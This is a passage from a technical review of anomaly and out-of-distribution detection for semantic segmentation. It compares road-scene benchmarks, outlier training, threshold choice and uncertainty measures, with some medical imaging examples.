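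Even if the test images are hidden, a detector may have trained on the same kinds of object. The fixed pasted set uses twelve classes from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television. All twelve are also COCO categories, so a detector trained on COCO outliers may have learned from hundreds of dogs before it is tested on a "previously unseen" dog.

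Test sets of real objects avoid this overlap more easily but are narrow. According to Chan and colleagues, LostAndFound has only seven types of object once images with people and bicycles are removed, and RoadObstacle21 has 31 types in eight scenes. Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that were available and plausible on a street, and photographed them in Germany and Switzerland. They warn that even their more varied sets are far too small to represent every possible anomaly and cannot be used to certify a detector for real roads.

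*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 datasets and groups them by the source of their anomalies. Each source can misrepresent real unknowns differently.

| Source of the anomalies | Example | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Objects pasted into photographs | Fishyscapes, pasted set | Edges, colours or missing shadows reveal the object |
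| Known classes withheld from training | BDD-Anomaly (motorcycles, bicycles, trains) | A withheld class may resemble one that remains |
| Proposals from an algorithm, checked by people | CODA-ONCE | The algorithm may overlook some kinds of object |
| Web search | RoadAnomaly21 | Cameras and places differ from the training data |
| Objects placed on real roads | RoadObstacle21 | The researchers choose the objects |
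| Simulation | StreetHazards | Most objects are not where they matter for driving |

The selection algorithm's omissions matter most when they exclude objects that networks confidently misclassify. For CODA-ONCE, the algorithm searched for clusters of laser points from unknown objects and kept those that an image-based object detector could not classify. If the detector had labelled a tree stump "car", the algorithm would have discarded it. Annotators added some objects by hand, but a set built this way probably contains too few objects that networks confidently mistake for something familiar.

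### Objects that look pasted

A network can learn to detect traces of pasting, such as a sharp outline or a missing shadow, instead of the object. If both the training outliers and the test objects are pasted, a detector that has learned only these traces can score well and still miss every real animal. For this reason, Shoeb and colleagues excluded the pasted Fishyscapes set from their survey.

Changes to the web set give some idea of how much such details matter. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues added motion blur, depth blur and simulated overexposure to make the pasted objects match the photographs. The AP of the best feature-density detector fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, and a nearest-neighbour detector's fell from 50.4% to 36.5%. Three detectors trained on outliers improved, and the one with an extra outlier class took first place with 56.8%. The objects also changed, so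 the drop does not measure the effect of artefacts alone. But because a few image filters may have reversed the ranking, it is weak evidence of which detector would find a real dog.

Blum and colleagues included real photographs partly to expose detectors that respond to image editing. The best density detector did about 25 times better than random guessing on the fixed pasted set but only 14 times better on the real objects. Dropout did 19 times better than random guessing on the pasted set and 33 times better on the real objects. This suggests that the density detector, unlike dropout, benefited from something about pasted objects that the real ones lack.

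### Outliers from unlabelled regions

The regions that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled, called void, are convenient outliers because they are already in the training images and do not need to be pasted in, but they transferred badly. The detector with an extra class for void regions reached an AP of 36.8% on RoadAnomaly21 but 9.2% on RoadObstacle21, below the 15.7% for softmax confidence.

The older segmentation network and the unfamiliar road surfaces could explain that result, but not the one on LostAndFound, whose images come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The void detector's AP on LostAndFound was 4.4%, while Monte Carlo dropout, on the same type of network, had 36.2%. Because the roads and the type of network were roughly constant, the outliers are the most likely cause of the void detector's low AP.

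The void detector's false alarms may lie on the road. Its FPR95 was 47.0% on the LostAndFound test, where ordinary pixels are counted only on the road, compared with 15.3% on the Fishyscapes validation images, which also come from LostAndFound but where ordinary pixels are counted throughout the scene. The two tests use different images, so this is only a plausible reading. Chan and colleagues also note that void regions are not strictly anomalies, because the network sees them in training.

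Training on void regions worked no better with a different loss. When Blum and colleagues trained a network to maximise entropy on these regions, its AP on real objects fell from 2.9% to 1.7%. The later version, which used COCO photographs as outliers, reached 30.0% on Fishyscapes' hidden real images. It also used a newer network, so the improvement cannot be credited to the outliers alone.

### The PEBAL result

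The failure of PEBAL is more puzzling. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*. It pastes COCO objects into Cityscapes images and retrains the last block of the network to give the pasted objects high energy and an extra class. Shoeb and colleagues list its AP on RoadObstacle21 as 4.98%, against 85.07% for maximised entropy, which was also trained with COCO. On the Fishyscapes validation images, PEBAL scores higher, at 58.8% against 41.3% for maximised entropy.

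The other measures help to locate the problem:

| Detector on RoadObstacle21 | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) | Mean overlap with true obstacles (%) | Mean share of a flagged patch that is obstacle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 4.98 | 12.68 | 29.91 | 7.55 |
| Softmax confidence | 15.72 | 16.60 | 19.72 | 15.93 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.07 | 0.75 | 47.87 | 62.64 |

PEBAL catches 95% of the obstacle pixels with fewer false alarms than softmax confidence, but its average precision (AP) is only a third as high. This can happen only if some ordinary road gets higher scores than most of the obstacles. PEBAL also flags large areas of harmless road.

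Domain shift is a plausible cause, since RoadObstacle21 includes snow, dirt and darkness, which Cityscapes lacks. The energy score could be especially sensitive to it. For example, logits of 5 and 1 give an energy of −5.02 and a largest probability of 0.98. If snow lowers both logits by 4, the energy rises to −1.02, which looks more anomalous, but the probabilities, and therefore the entropy, do not change.

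But this cannot be the whole explanation, because other energy-based detectors did well on the same roads. The method of Liu and colleagues, which also trains on COCO objects, reached 85.9%. Its extra loss on ordinary street pixels may explain the difference from PEBAL. The cause could equally be another detail of PEBAL's training or a fault in the submitted run, and no published test shows which explanation is right.

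The effect of domain shift also varies between detectors. Outlier-trained RbA has an FPR95 of 0.08% on RoadObstacle21 and 22.57% on LostAndFound, although LostAndFound is much closer to Cityscapes.

To isolate domain shift, a benchmark would have to compare networks trained on the test region's own roads with networks trained elsewhere. ISSU, a more recent road benchmark, has in-domain and cross-domain tests for this purpose. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) used ISSU to test a detector trained without outliers. The paper claims the best published results on RoadObstacle21 but only "strong performance" on ISSU, so a lead on one benchmark again did not clearly carry over to another.

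### Choosing the outliers

If outliers look too different from the training images, a network can detect them without learning that they belong to no known class. COCO photographs come from many cameras, whereas Cityscapes images all look similar, so the network can find a COCO object pasted into a Cityscapes image by its colours and texture.

In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation*, Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues (2023) tested this by redrawing COCO objects in the Cityscapes style before pasting them in, using a generative model trained on Cityscapes. They kept the objects, the loss and the network the same. The table gives the results on real objects from Fishyscapes for five scores computed from the same logits.

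| Score | AP, original style (%) | AP, Cityscapes style (%) | FPR95, original style (%) | FPR95, Cityscapes style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.3 | 51.2 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Entropy | 47.1 | 63.5 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| Largest logit | 51.8 | 67.4 | 12.6 | 9.4 |
| Energy | 52.3 | 69.9 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| Largest minus smallest logit | 45.0 | 66.3 | 9.1 | 5.7 |

Redrawing the objects raised AP by 16 to 21 points for every score. All five versions had a lower AP than PEBAL on the same type of network (59.8%) with the original style, but four had a higher AP with the new style. Unless methods are compared with the same outliers, an improvement that came from the images can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the loss function.

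These test images share the Cityscapes style, so the experiment favours outliers redrawn to match it. On RoadAnomaly, whose images come from the web, all the detectors Zhang and colleagues compared, including their own, had APs below 50% and FPR95s above 35%, and they suspect domain shift is the cause. Redrawing outliers to match the training images cannot teach a network what other roads look like.

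Outliers can also be too close to the known classes. COCO contains cars and people, and a van or a rickshaw in an outlier photograph may look like a Cityscapes car. The maximised-entropy loss shows how much damage such an overlap could do. Its outlier term had a weight of 0.9 and its normal term a weight of 0.1. Let r be how common a certain look is among outlier pixels, relative to its frequency among familiar pixels labelled "car". If the network cannot tell the two apart, the probability of "car" that minimises the loss is:

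**p(car) = (0.1 + 0.9r/19) / (0.1 + 0.9r)**

If the look is equally common in both sets (r = 1), the probability falls to 0.15 and the entropy rises to 98% of its maximum. Even if the look is ten times rarer among the outliers, the probability is only 0.55 and the entropy is 67% of its maximum. That is above the 30% cutoff used with this loss, so the detector would still flag these cars as unknown. If the look is a hundred times rarer, the probability is 0.92 and the entropy stays below the cutoff. This is why the road-scene teams remove every COCO photograph that contains a Cityscapes class.

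Test sets need the same care. BDD-Anomaly withholds trains but keeps buses, which look similar. Vistas-NP, a set of more than 11,000 images, avoids this problem by withholding every class of human instead, according to Bogdoll and colleagues. This makes the labels cleaner, but the test leaves out unknown objects that resemble known ones, which are probably the hardest to detect.

Training on diverse outliers should help, because a network that has learned from many kinds of object is less likely to memorise a few, but how much it helps is largely unknown. Shoeb and colleagues note that little research examines the choice of outliers and that current benchmarks contain few object categories, so a poor choice might not be apparent from the results. Tian and colleagues argue that a large share of outliers in training can bias the network towards labelling familiar things as anomalous, and Zhang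 and colleagues pasted objects into training images with a probability of only 0.1.

### Setting the threshold

A detector trained without outliers still needs a threshold, and many developers choose it using surrogate data. In SAFe, Delić and colleagues avoid training on outliers because they think the quality and coverage of the outliers limit a detector's performance. But to separate individual objects, they use the threshold with the best F1 on labelled validation images, so the result still depends on the anomalies in those images.

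An example shows what each way of choosing the threshold can guarantee. Suppose the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for dry road, 1 for snowy road, 1.5 for real obstacles and 4 for pasted objects. One developer sets the threshold to catch 95% of pasted-object pixels, and another sets it to flag 5% of dry-road pixels.

| Rule for the threshold | Threshold | Pasted objects caught | Real obstacles caught | Dry road flagged | Snowy road flagged |
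|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 95% of pasted objects | 2.36 | 95% | 20% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Flag 5% of dry road | 1.64 | 99% | 44% | 5% | 26% |

The first rule catches 95% of the pasted objects, as intended, but misses four-fifths of the real obstacles. The developer could not discover this from the scores of the pasted objects and the dry road, because those scores would be the same whether real obstacles had a mean score of 4 or 0.

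The second rule controls false alarms on dry road but not how many obstacles the detector misses, which again depends on scores the developer has never seen. It also stops controlling false alarms when the road changes. In the example, they rise from 5% to 26% on snow. Similarly, in the liver scans described earlier, the surface-overlap detector passed 88% of good segmentations at its own hospital but 77% at others.

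Familiar data are plentiful, so a developer can check the false alarm rate again for each new city, season or scanner. This check needs independent images, because neighbouring pixels tend to receive similar scores, and a million pixels from one snowy street are little better than one example of snow.

Benchmarks can hide this difficulty. SegmentMeIfYouCan's default procedure sets its threshold using the labels of the test images. It also deletes flagged patches smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues based these limits on the smallest true anomalies, so the limits also come from the test labels. AP does not depend on the threshold or the size limits, but the counts of missed obstacles and false alarms do. Teams may submit masks made with their own threshold, and those results are closer to what a car could achieve.

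### Varying one thing at a time

Most of these comparisons change the objects, the roads, the network and the score at the same time. *ValUES* (2024) provides a more systematic test framework that introduces known sources of uncertainty into the data, then varies the sampling method, the uncertainty measure and the way of combining pixel scores into an image score.

The simplest test used images of spheres and cubes. To create aleatoric uncertainty, the researchers blurred the edges of the spheres and simulated three annotators who drew the outlines differently. To create epistemic uncertainty, they changed the colour, shape or position of the objects in the test images. A second test used lung nodules outlined by four annotators. Networks trained on benign nodules were tested on malignant ones, and networks trained on textured nodules were tested on untextured ones.

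The street-scene experiment used images from the computer game GTA5 for training and Cityscapes for testing. The labels of five classes, including car and road, were randomly replaced with an invented second label one time in three. Even a perfect network should then give "car" a probability of only 2/3 on a car pixel. The total variance is 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25, and all of it is aleatoric. A detector based on total uncertainty would therefore give high scores to ordinary cars, whereas one based on epistemic uncertainty should not.

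The results support using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. Epistemic measures had an above-average AUROC on every dataset and mostly beat measures of total uncertainty. Their advantage was larger when the familiar images were more ambiguous, as the variance split predicts. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty worked on the spheres and cubes, but on the lung scans the epistemic measures often rose where the annotators disagreed, which should have affected only the aleatoric measures.

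Ensembles were the only sampling method that did better than average on every dataset. This strengthens the suspicion that the near-random ensemble result in SegmentMeIfYouCan came from a faulty implementation. Running one network on several altered copies of the image performed almost as well and took less compute.

How the pixel uncertainties were combined mattered as much as the uncertainty measure. On the malignant nodules, switching between taking the most uncertain patch and averaging the pixels above a threshold made more difference than the typical variation from all the other choices. No single method was best everywhere, so the researchers recommend trying several, which takes little work because it requires no retraining.

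Trying several methods requires OOD images, however, and the choice then depends on how well those images represent later inputs. All the real-image tests in *ValUES* are domain shifts that add no new kinds of object. Malignant nodules are still nodules, and Cityscapes contains the same classes as GTA5. Moving from GTA5's game images to Cityscapes photographs changes nearly every pixel, so detecting that change is little evidence that a method can find a small box on a familiar street. *ValUES* also measured disagreement by mutual information instead of variance.

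## Confident errors that remain

Variance across sampled networks cannot detect an error that all of them make with high confidence. Such errors have several causes, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

### Unknown objects that resemble known classes

Blum and colleagues give the example of a tiger in a street scene, which a standard segmentation network labels "person" with high confidence. Cityscapes has no animal class, so every available label is wrong. The example covers only one network, so it doesn't show whether the variance across several would be high. If other networks chose "rider" or "vegetation", the variance would reveal the error. But if the tiger's shape and texture led every network to choose "person", the variance would be as low as for the tree stump at pixel C.

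A known class can cause the same kind of error when it looks unfamiliar. In *Fool Me Once*, Williams, Gadd and colleagues (2021) show a standard network confidently labelling the shirt of a pedestrian very close to the camera as "sky". Their own detector, trained with ImageNet photographs as outliers, marks the pedestrian as OOD. They explain that its training images included no pedestrian so close. The OOD label stops a car from treating the shirt as sky, but does not identify the pedestrian as a person.

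ImageNet also contains cars and people, and the team did not remove them. Instead, the first stage of training ignores the 20% of outlier features that most resemble those of known classes. This reduces the risk of false alarms on ordinary cars, but it probably also discards the unknown objects that look most like known classes, which are the most important ones for a detector to learn.

Chan and colleagues break down their RoadAnomaly21 results by type of object. Of the 100 images, 59 have only animals as unknown objects, 23 have only vehicles, such as jet skis, rickshaws and carriages, and 11 have only other things, such as cones and tents. The table gives AP in per cent, with FPR95 in brackets.

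| Detector | Animals | Vehicles | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.8 (74.0) | 35.2 (72.2) | 20.1 (62.3) |
| Deep ensemble | 16.7 (91.3) | 18.8 (89.7) | 10.4 (85.6) |
| Maximised entropy, trained on outliers | 92.2 (7.2) | 79.0 (17.8) | 51.6 (18.3) |

Outlier training helps with every type, but most with animals. FPR95 is safer than AP for comparing columns, because AP also depends on how much of the image the objects fill. FPR95 more than doubles from animals to vehicles. When Chan and colleagues count objects instead of pixels, the F1 score of maximised entropy drops from 41.9% on animals to 16.2% on vehicles.

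The outlier set is a likely reason. COCO has many photographs of dogs, cows and horses, but the team removes any photograph that contains a car, bus or truck, so the network sees few vehicles labelled as outliers. Dropout does about equally badly on animals and vehicles, perhaps because some of its samples label a rickshaw as a car and others label it as a truck.

### Objects too small to change the prediction

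An obstacle can also be so small that it barely affects the prediction. Segmentation networks compute many of their features on a coarser grid than the image. The smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 has 18 pixels, so if each grid cell covers 8 × 8 pixels, it fills little more than a quarter of one cell, and the rest is road. Every sampled network may then confidently predict "road".

Chan and colleagues sorted the obstacles into eight groups by size, up to 77,435 pixels, and counted those on which a detector flagged no pixels. These complete misses were noticeably common among the smallest obstacles and became rarer as size increased. Maximised entropy did much better than the sampling methods but followed the same trend.

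The next table compares whole test sets. An object counts as missed if its overlap with the detector's output is 0.5 or less. False alarms are in brackets.

| Test set | Objects | Mean size (% of image) | Missed by dropout | Missed by ensemble | Missed by maximised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 262 | 4.12 | 225 (1,391) | 233 (1,511) | 115 (421) |
| RoadObstacle21 | 388 | 0.10 | 375 (2,784) | 365 (3,768) | 177 (158) |
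| LostAndFound | 1,709 | 0.08 | 1,453 (1,641) | 1,604 (5,649) | 781 (598) |
| LiDAR-guided small obstacles | 1,203 | 0.03 | 1,200 (1,407) | not tested | 1,184 (586) |

Maximised entropy misses about 45% of the objects in each of the first three sets, while dropout and the ensemble miss at least 85%. The earlier doubts about the network used for the dropout results, and about the ensemble as a whole, also apply here. Outlier training hardly helps on the smallest obstacles, where maximised entropy misses 98%. Those images are also dark and blurred, because the dataset is meant to test cameras together with laser sensors. Size alone doesn't explain the first three rows either, since the objects in RoadAnomaly21 are on average about 40 times larger than those in RoadObstacle21, yet maximised entropy misses nearly the same share of both.

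On RoadObstacle21, the benchmark discards flagged patches smaller than 50 pixels, which makes some small obstacles impossible to find. Any remaining patch can overlap an isolated obstacle of n pixels by at most n/50, so an obstacle of 25 pixels or fewer can never exceed the overlap threshold of 0.5. Shoeb and colleagues object that the rule may underrate methods that detect fine structures.

Keeping the small patches barely changes the number of misses. Without the rule that discards them, dropout still misses 375 obstacles, and its false alarms rise from 2,784 to 20,727. Maximised entropy still misses 177, and its false alarms rise from 158 to 758. A lower threshold on the pixel scores would find more obstacles but cause even more false alarms. The benchmark chooses the threshold with the best pixel-level F1, and the largest obstacle contributes as many pixels to that score as about 4,300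 of the smallest.

Poor visibility has a similar effect. The AP of maximised entropy drops from 98.6% on gravel to 43.2% on a wet road that reflects the sun, and that of dropout drops from 27.9% to 0.2%.

### Scans segmented wrongly without warning

The medical counterpart is a silent failure, a wrong segmentation produced without any warning. Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues (2021) studied such failures in CT scans in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used version of the U-Net that adapts its settings to each dataset, on scans from several institutions.

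Their detector computes the Mahalanobis distance between the features of a new scan and those of the training data. It needs no change to the network or its training, so a hospital can add it to an existing model. They report that it effectively detected the scans that the network segmented incorrectly. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) continues this work.

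Feature distance can reveal a silent failure even when all the sampled networks produce the same wrong outline. In the chest CT tests by Vasiliuk and colleagues, it missed far fewer OOD scans than dropout or an ensemble. But those tests used networks trained on lung nodules and measured how well each method detected unfamiliar scans, not bad segmentations. In the medical benchmark, comparing an ensemble's masks worked better than feature distance for finding bad segmentations.

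Metal implants and medical devices can also cause wrong outlines. Teichmann and colleagues detected 12 of their 13 implant scans using epistemic variance, but with so few scans, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 64% to 99.8%.

In the study's published peer reviews, one reviewer found it unsurprising that sampling can locate large physical objects, and objected that the team had not compared its method with feature distance. Two reviewers asked whether the variance scores follow a normal distribution, an assumption used to set the threshold of 10.64. There are too few test scans to settle this. The threshold should flag 10% of ordinary scans, and it flagged one of 20. Even if the assumption were exactly right, it would flag at most one of 20 ordinary scans 39% of the time.

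A reviewer praised filtering out variance along organ boundaries because it highlights the larger errors. But if an applicator pushes the edge of an organ slightly out of place, the resulting disagreement may lie in the band the filter removes.

### Equal scores, unequal errors

Some errors do produce disagreement, but the score does not show how serious they are. Toure and Stephens (2026) demonstrate this in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, though for image classification, not segmentation. Their network sorts photographs of the retina into four grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Grades 0 and 1 are safe, while grades 2 and 3 require treatment.

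When the network classified grade 3 as grade 0, an error that could leave a patient untreated, the mutual information was 0.024 nats. When it classified grade 3 as grade 2, which still leads to treatment, the mutual information was 0.027 nats. A detector that uses mutual information therefore gives the two errors almost the same uncertainty score, with the more dangerous one scoring slightly lower.

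Toure and Stephens therefore divide mutual information among the classes. If p is the probability of one class across the sampled networks, its share is:

**C = variance of p / (2 × mean of p)**

The formula comes from approximating the entropy curve by a parabola around the mean prediction. The shares of all the classes add up to roughly the mutual information, and the approximation is closest when the samples differ little. At pixel B, where the networks' predictions conflict, each class has a share of 0.2025 nats. The sum is 0.405 nats, while the exact mutual information is 0.495 nats.

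Dividing the variance by the mean makes rare classes more comparable with common ones. The variance of a probability with mean m is at most m(1 − m), so a class with a mean of 0.06 cannot have a variance above about 0.056, however strongly the networks disagree. After the division, a class with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 has the same value, 0.02, as one with a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.001.

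The two errors differ in how the uncertainty is shared among the grades. In the dangerous miss, grade 2 accounted for most of the uncertainty, so a rule that refers patients with a high share for grade 2 or 3 would tend to catch it. In the milder error, the share for grade 0 was elevated instead.

Toure and Stephens tested such a rule by referring the most uncertain 20% of patients to a doctor. Among the remaining patients, the network had graded 30.2% of serious cases as safe. The figure was 33.9% when mutual information was used to choose the referrals, and 40.9% when the summed variance of the two serious grades was used, which was no better than plain entropy. The paper's main reported improvement over mutual information, 34.7%, is an average over all referral rates. At the realistic rate of 20%, the improvement is about 11%.

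The result also depends on how the networks are sampled. With Monte Carlo dropout, the new rule was hardly better than mutual information over the full range of referral rates. A different score, which counts only uncertainty about whether a grade is safe or serious, cut the average error by more than half.

In a street scene, the same breakdown could distinguish a pixel whose predictions vary between road and pavement from one whose predictions vary between road and person, though Toure and Stephens leave such tasks to future work. The breakdown cannot help with the stump at pixel C, where every class has a share of zero.

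Deliberately altered inputs can also produce wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

### Adding an outlier score

A second score is useful only if it is high for errors that the first one misses. Suppose a variance detector and a second detector each catch 60% of unknown objects and wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images, and an image is flagged if either detector flags it. If their results are independent, the pair catches 84% of the objects and wrongly flags 9.75% of the ordinary images. If both miss the same objects, the pair still catches only 60%, but the false alarms can nearly double.

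Averaging the outlier and variance scores can miss an object that one of them would detect alone. If the outlier score is 0.9 and the variance score is 0, the average is 0.45, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

According to Shoeb and colleagues, UNO (2024) combines two scores, one from its outlier-trained component and one from a "void" class. Neither score measures disagreement between sampled networks, so UNO's success is not evidence that predictive variance detects out-of-distribution inputs.

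UNO's false alarm rate (FPR95) on RoadObstacle21 is 0.16%, compared with about 50% for dropout. Catching 1,140 of the 1,200 obstacle pixels in every million pixels would mean wrongly flagging about 625 road pixels with UNO and almost 200,000 with dropout. UNO's mean overlap with the true obstacles is 71%, the highest in the survey, while dropout's is 5%. Each obstacle counts equally in this average, so UNO probably finds many small ones, although the survey gives no breakdown by size.

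Most of this performance comes from EAM, the earlier detector that UNO extends. EAM already combined several scores and was trained on outliers, and it has an FPR95 of 0.52% and a mean overlap of 66%. UNO lowers the FPR95 and raises the overlap, but the average share of a flagged patch that is obstacle falls from 76.5% to 72.2%, so UNO marks somewhat more harmless road around the obstacles it finds.

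An outlier score can detect a tiger even if every network would classify it as a person, provided that the training outliers included similar animals. It is less likely to detect a rickshaw or a nearby pedestrian's shirt, because outlier sets exclude ordinary vehicles and people. UNO also uses a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

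SynBoost adds uncertainty to a different kind of detector, image resynthesis. The network that compares the original and resynthesized images also receives a map of the entropy at each pixel and a map of how close the two largest class probabilities are. On RoadObstacle21, SynBoost missed 185 obstacles and raised 363 false alarms, compared with 334 and 773 for plain resynthesis. On RoadAnomaly21, it missed more objects than plain resynthesis (178 against 153) and had a higher FPR95 (61.9% against 25.9%). SynBoost also used OOD training data and a more accurate segmentation network, so either change may have causes other than the uncertainty maps.

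Even a strong detector can miss some objects completely. LR, one of the detectors in the survey, uses Segment Anything, a large pretrained model that outlines an object when given a prompt, such as a point on it. On LostAndFound, LR has the second-highest AP (83.7%) but an FPR95 of 100%, which means it would have to flag the entire road to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. Shoeb and colleagues point out that an object without a prompt gets no mask, so LR presumably gives some obstacles the same score as empty road.

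### Adding feature distance

Chan and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence on the same segmentation network. On LostAndFound, whose images resemble those in Cityscapes, Mahalanobis distance detected 583 obstacles with 2,314 false alarms, while softmax confidence detected 134 with 602. On RoadAnomaly21, where the whole scene often looks unfamiliar, Mahalanobis distance detected fewer objects than softmax confidence (21 against 29) and produced twice as many false alarms. Chan and colleagues attribute the weakness of such methods to domain shift. Mahalanobis distance also took 64 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for softmax confidence.

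Feature distance could detect the nearby pedestrian's shirt, a scan with an implant, or a lung scan on which all the networks agree on the wrong outline. It would detect the tiger only if the network's features separate tigers from people, which ordinary training does not ensure. It helps little with very small obstacles, because their features mostly represent road. On the LiDAR-guided set, it found 66 of the 1,203 obstacles and raised 4,882 false alarms.

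A distance detector may flag every scan from a hospital's new scanner, even if the networks segment most of them well. The hospital could instead flag a scan only when the distance is large and the networks' masks disagree. That would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also miss every scan on which the networks agree on a wrong mask, and the distance detector was added to catch those scans.
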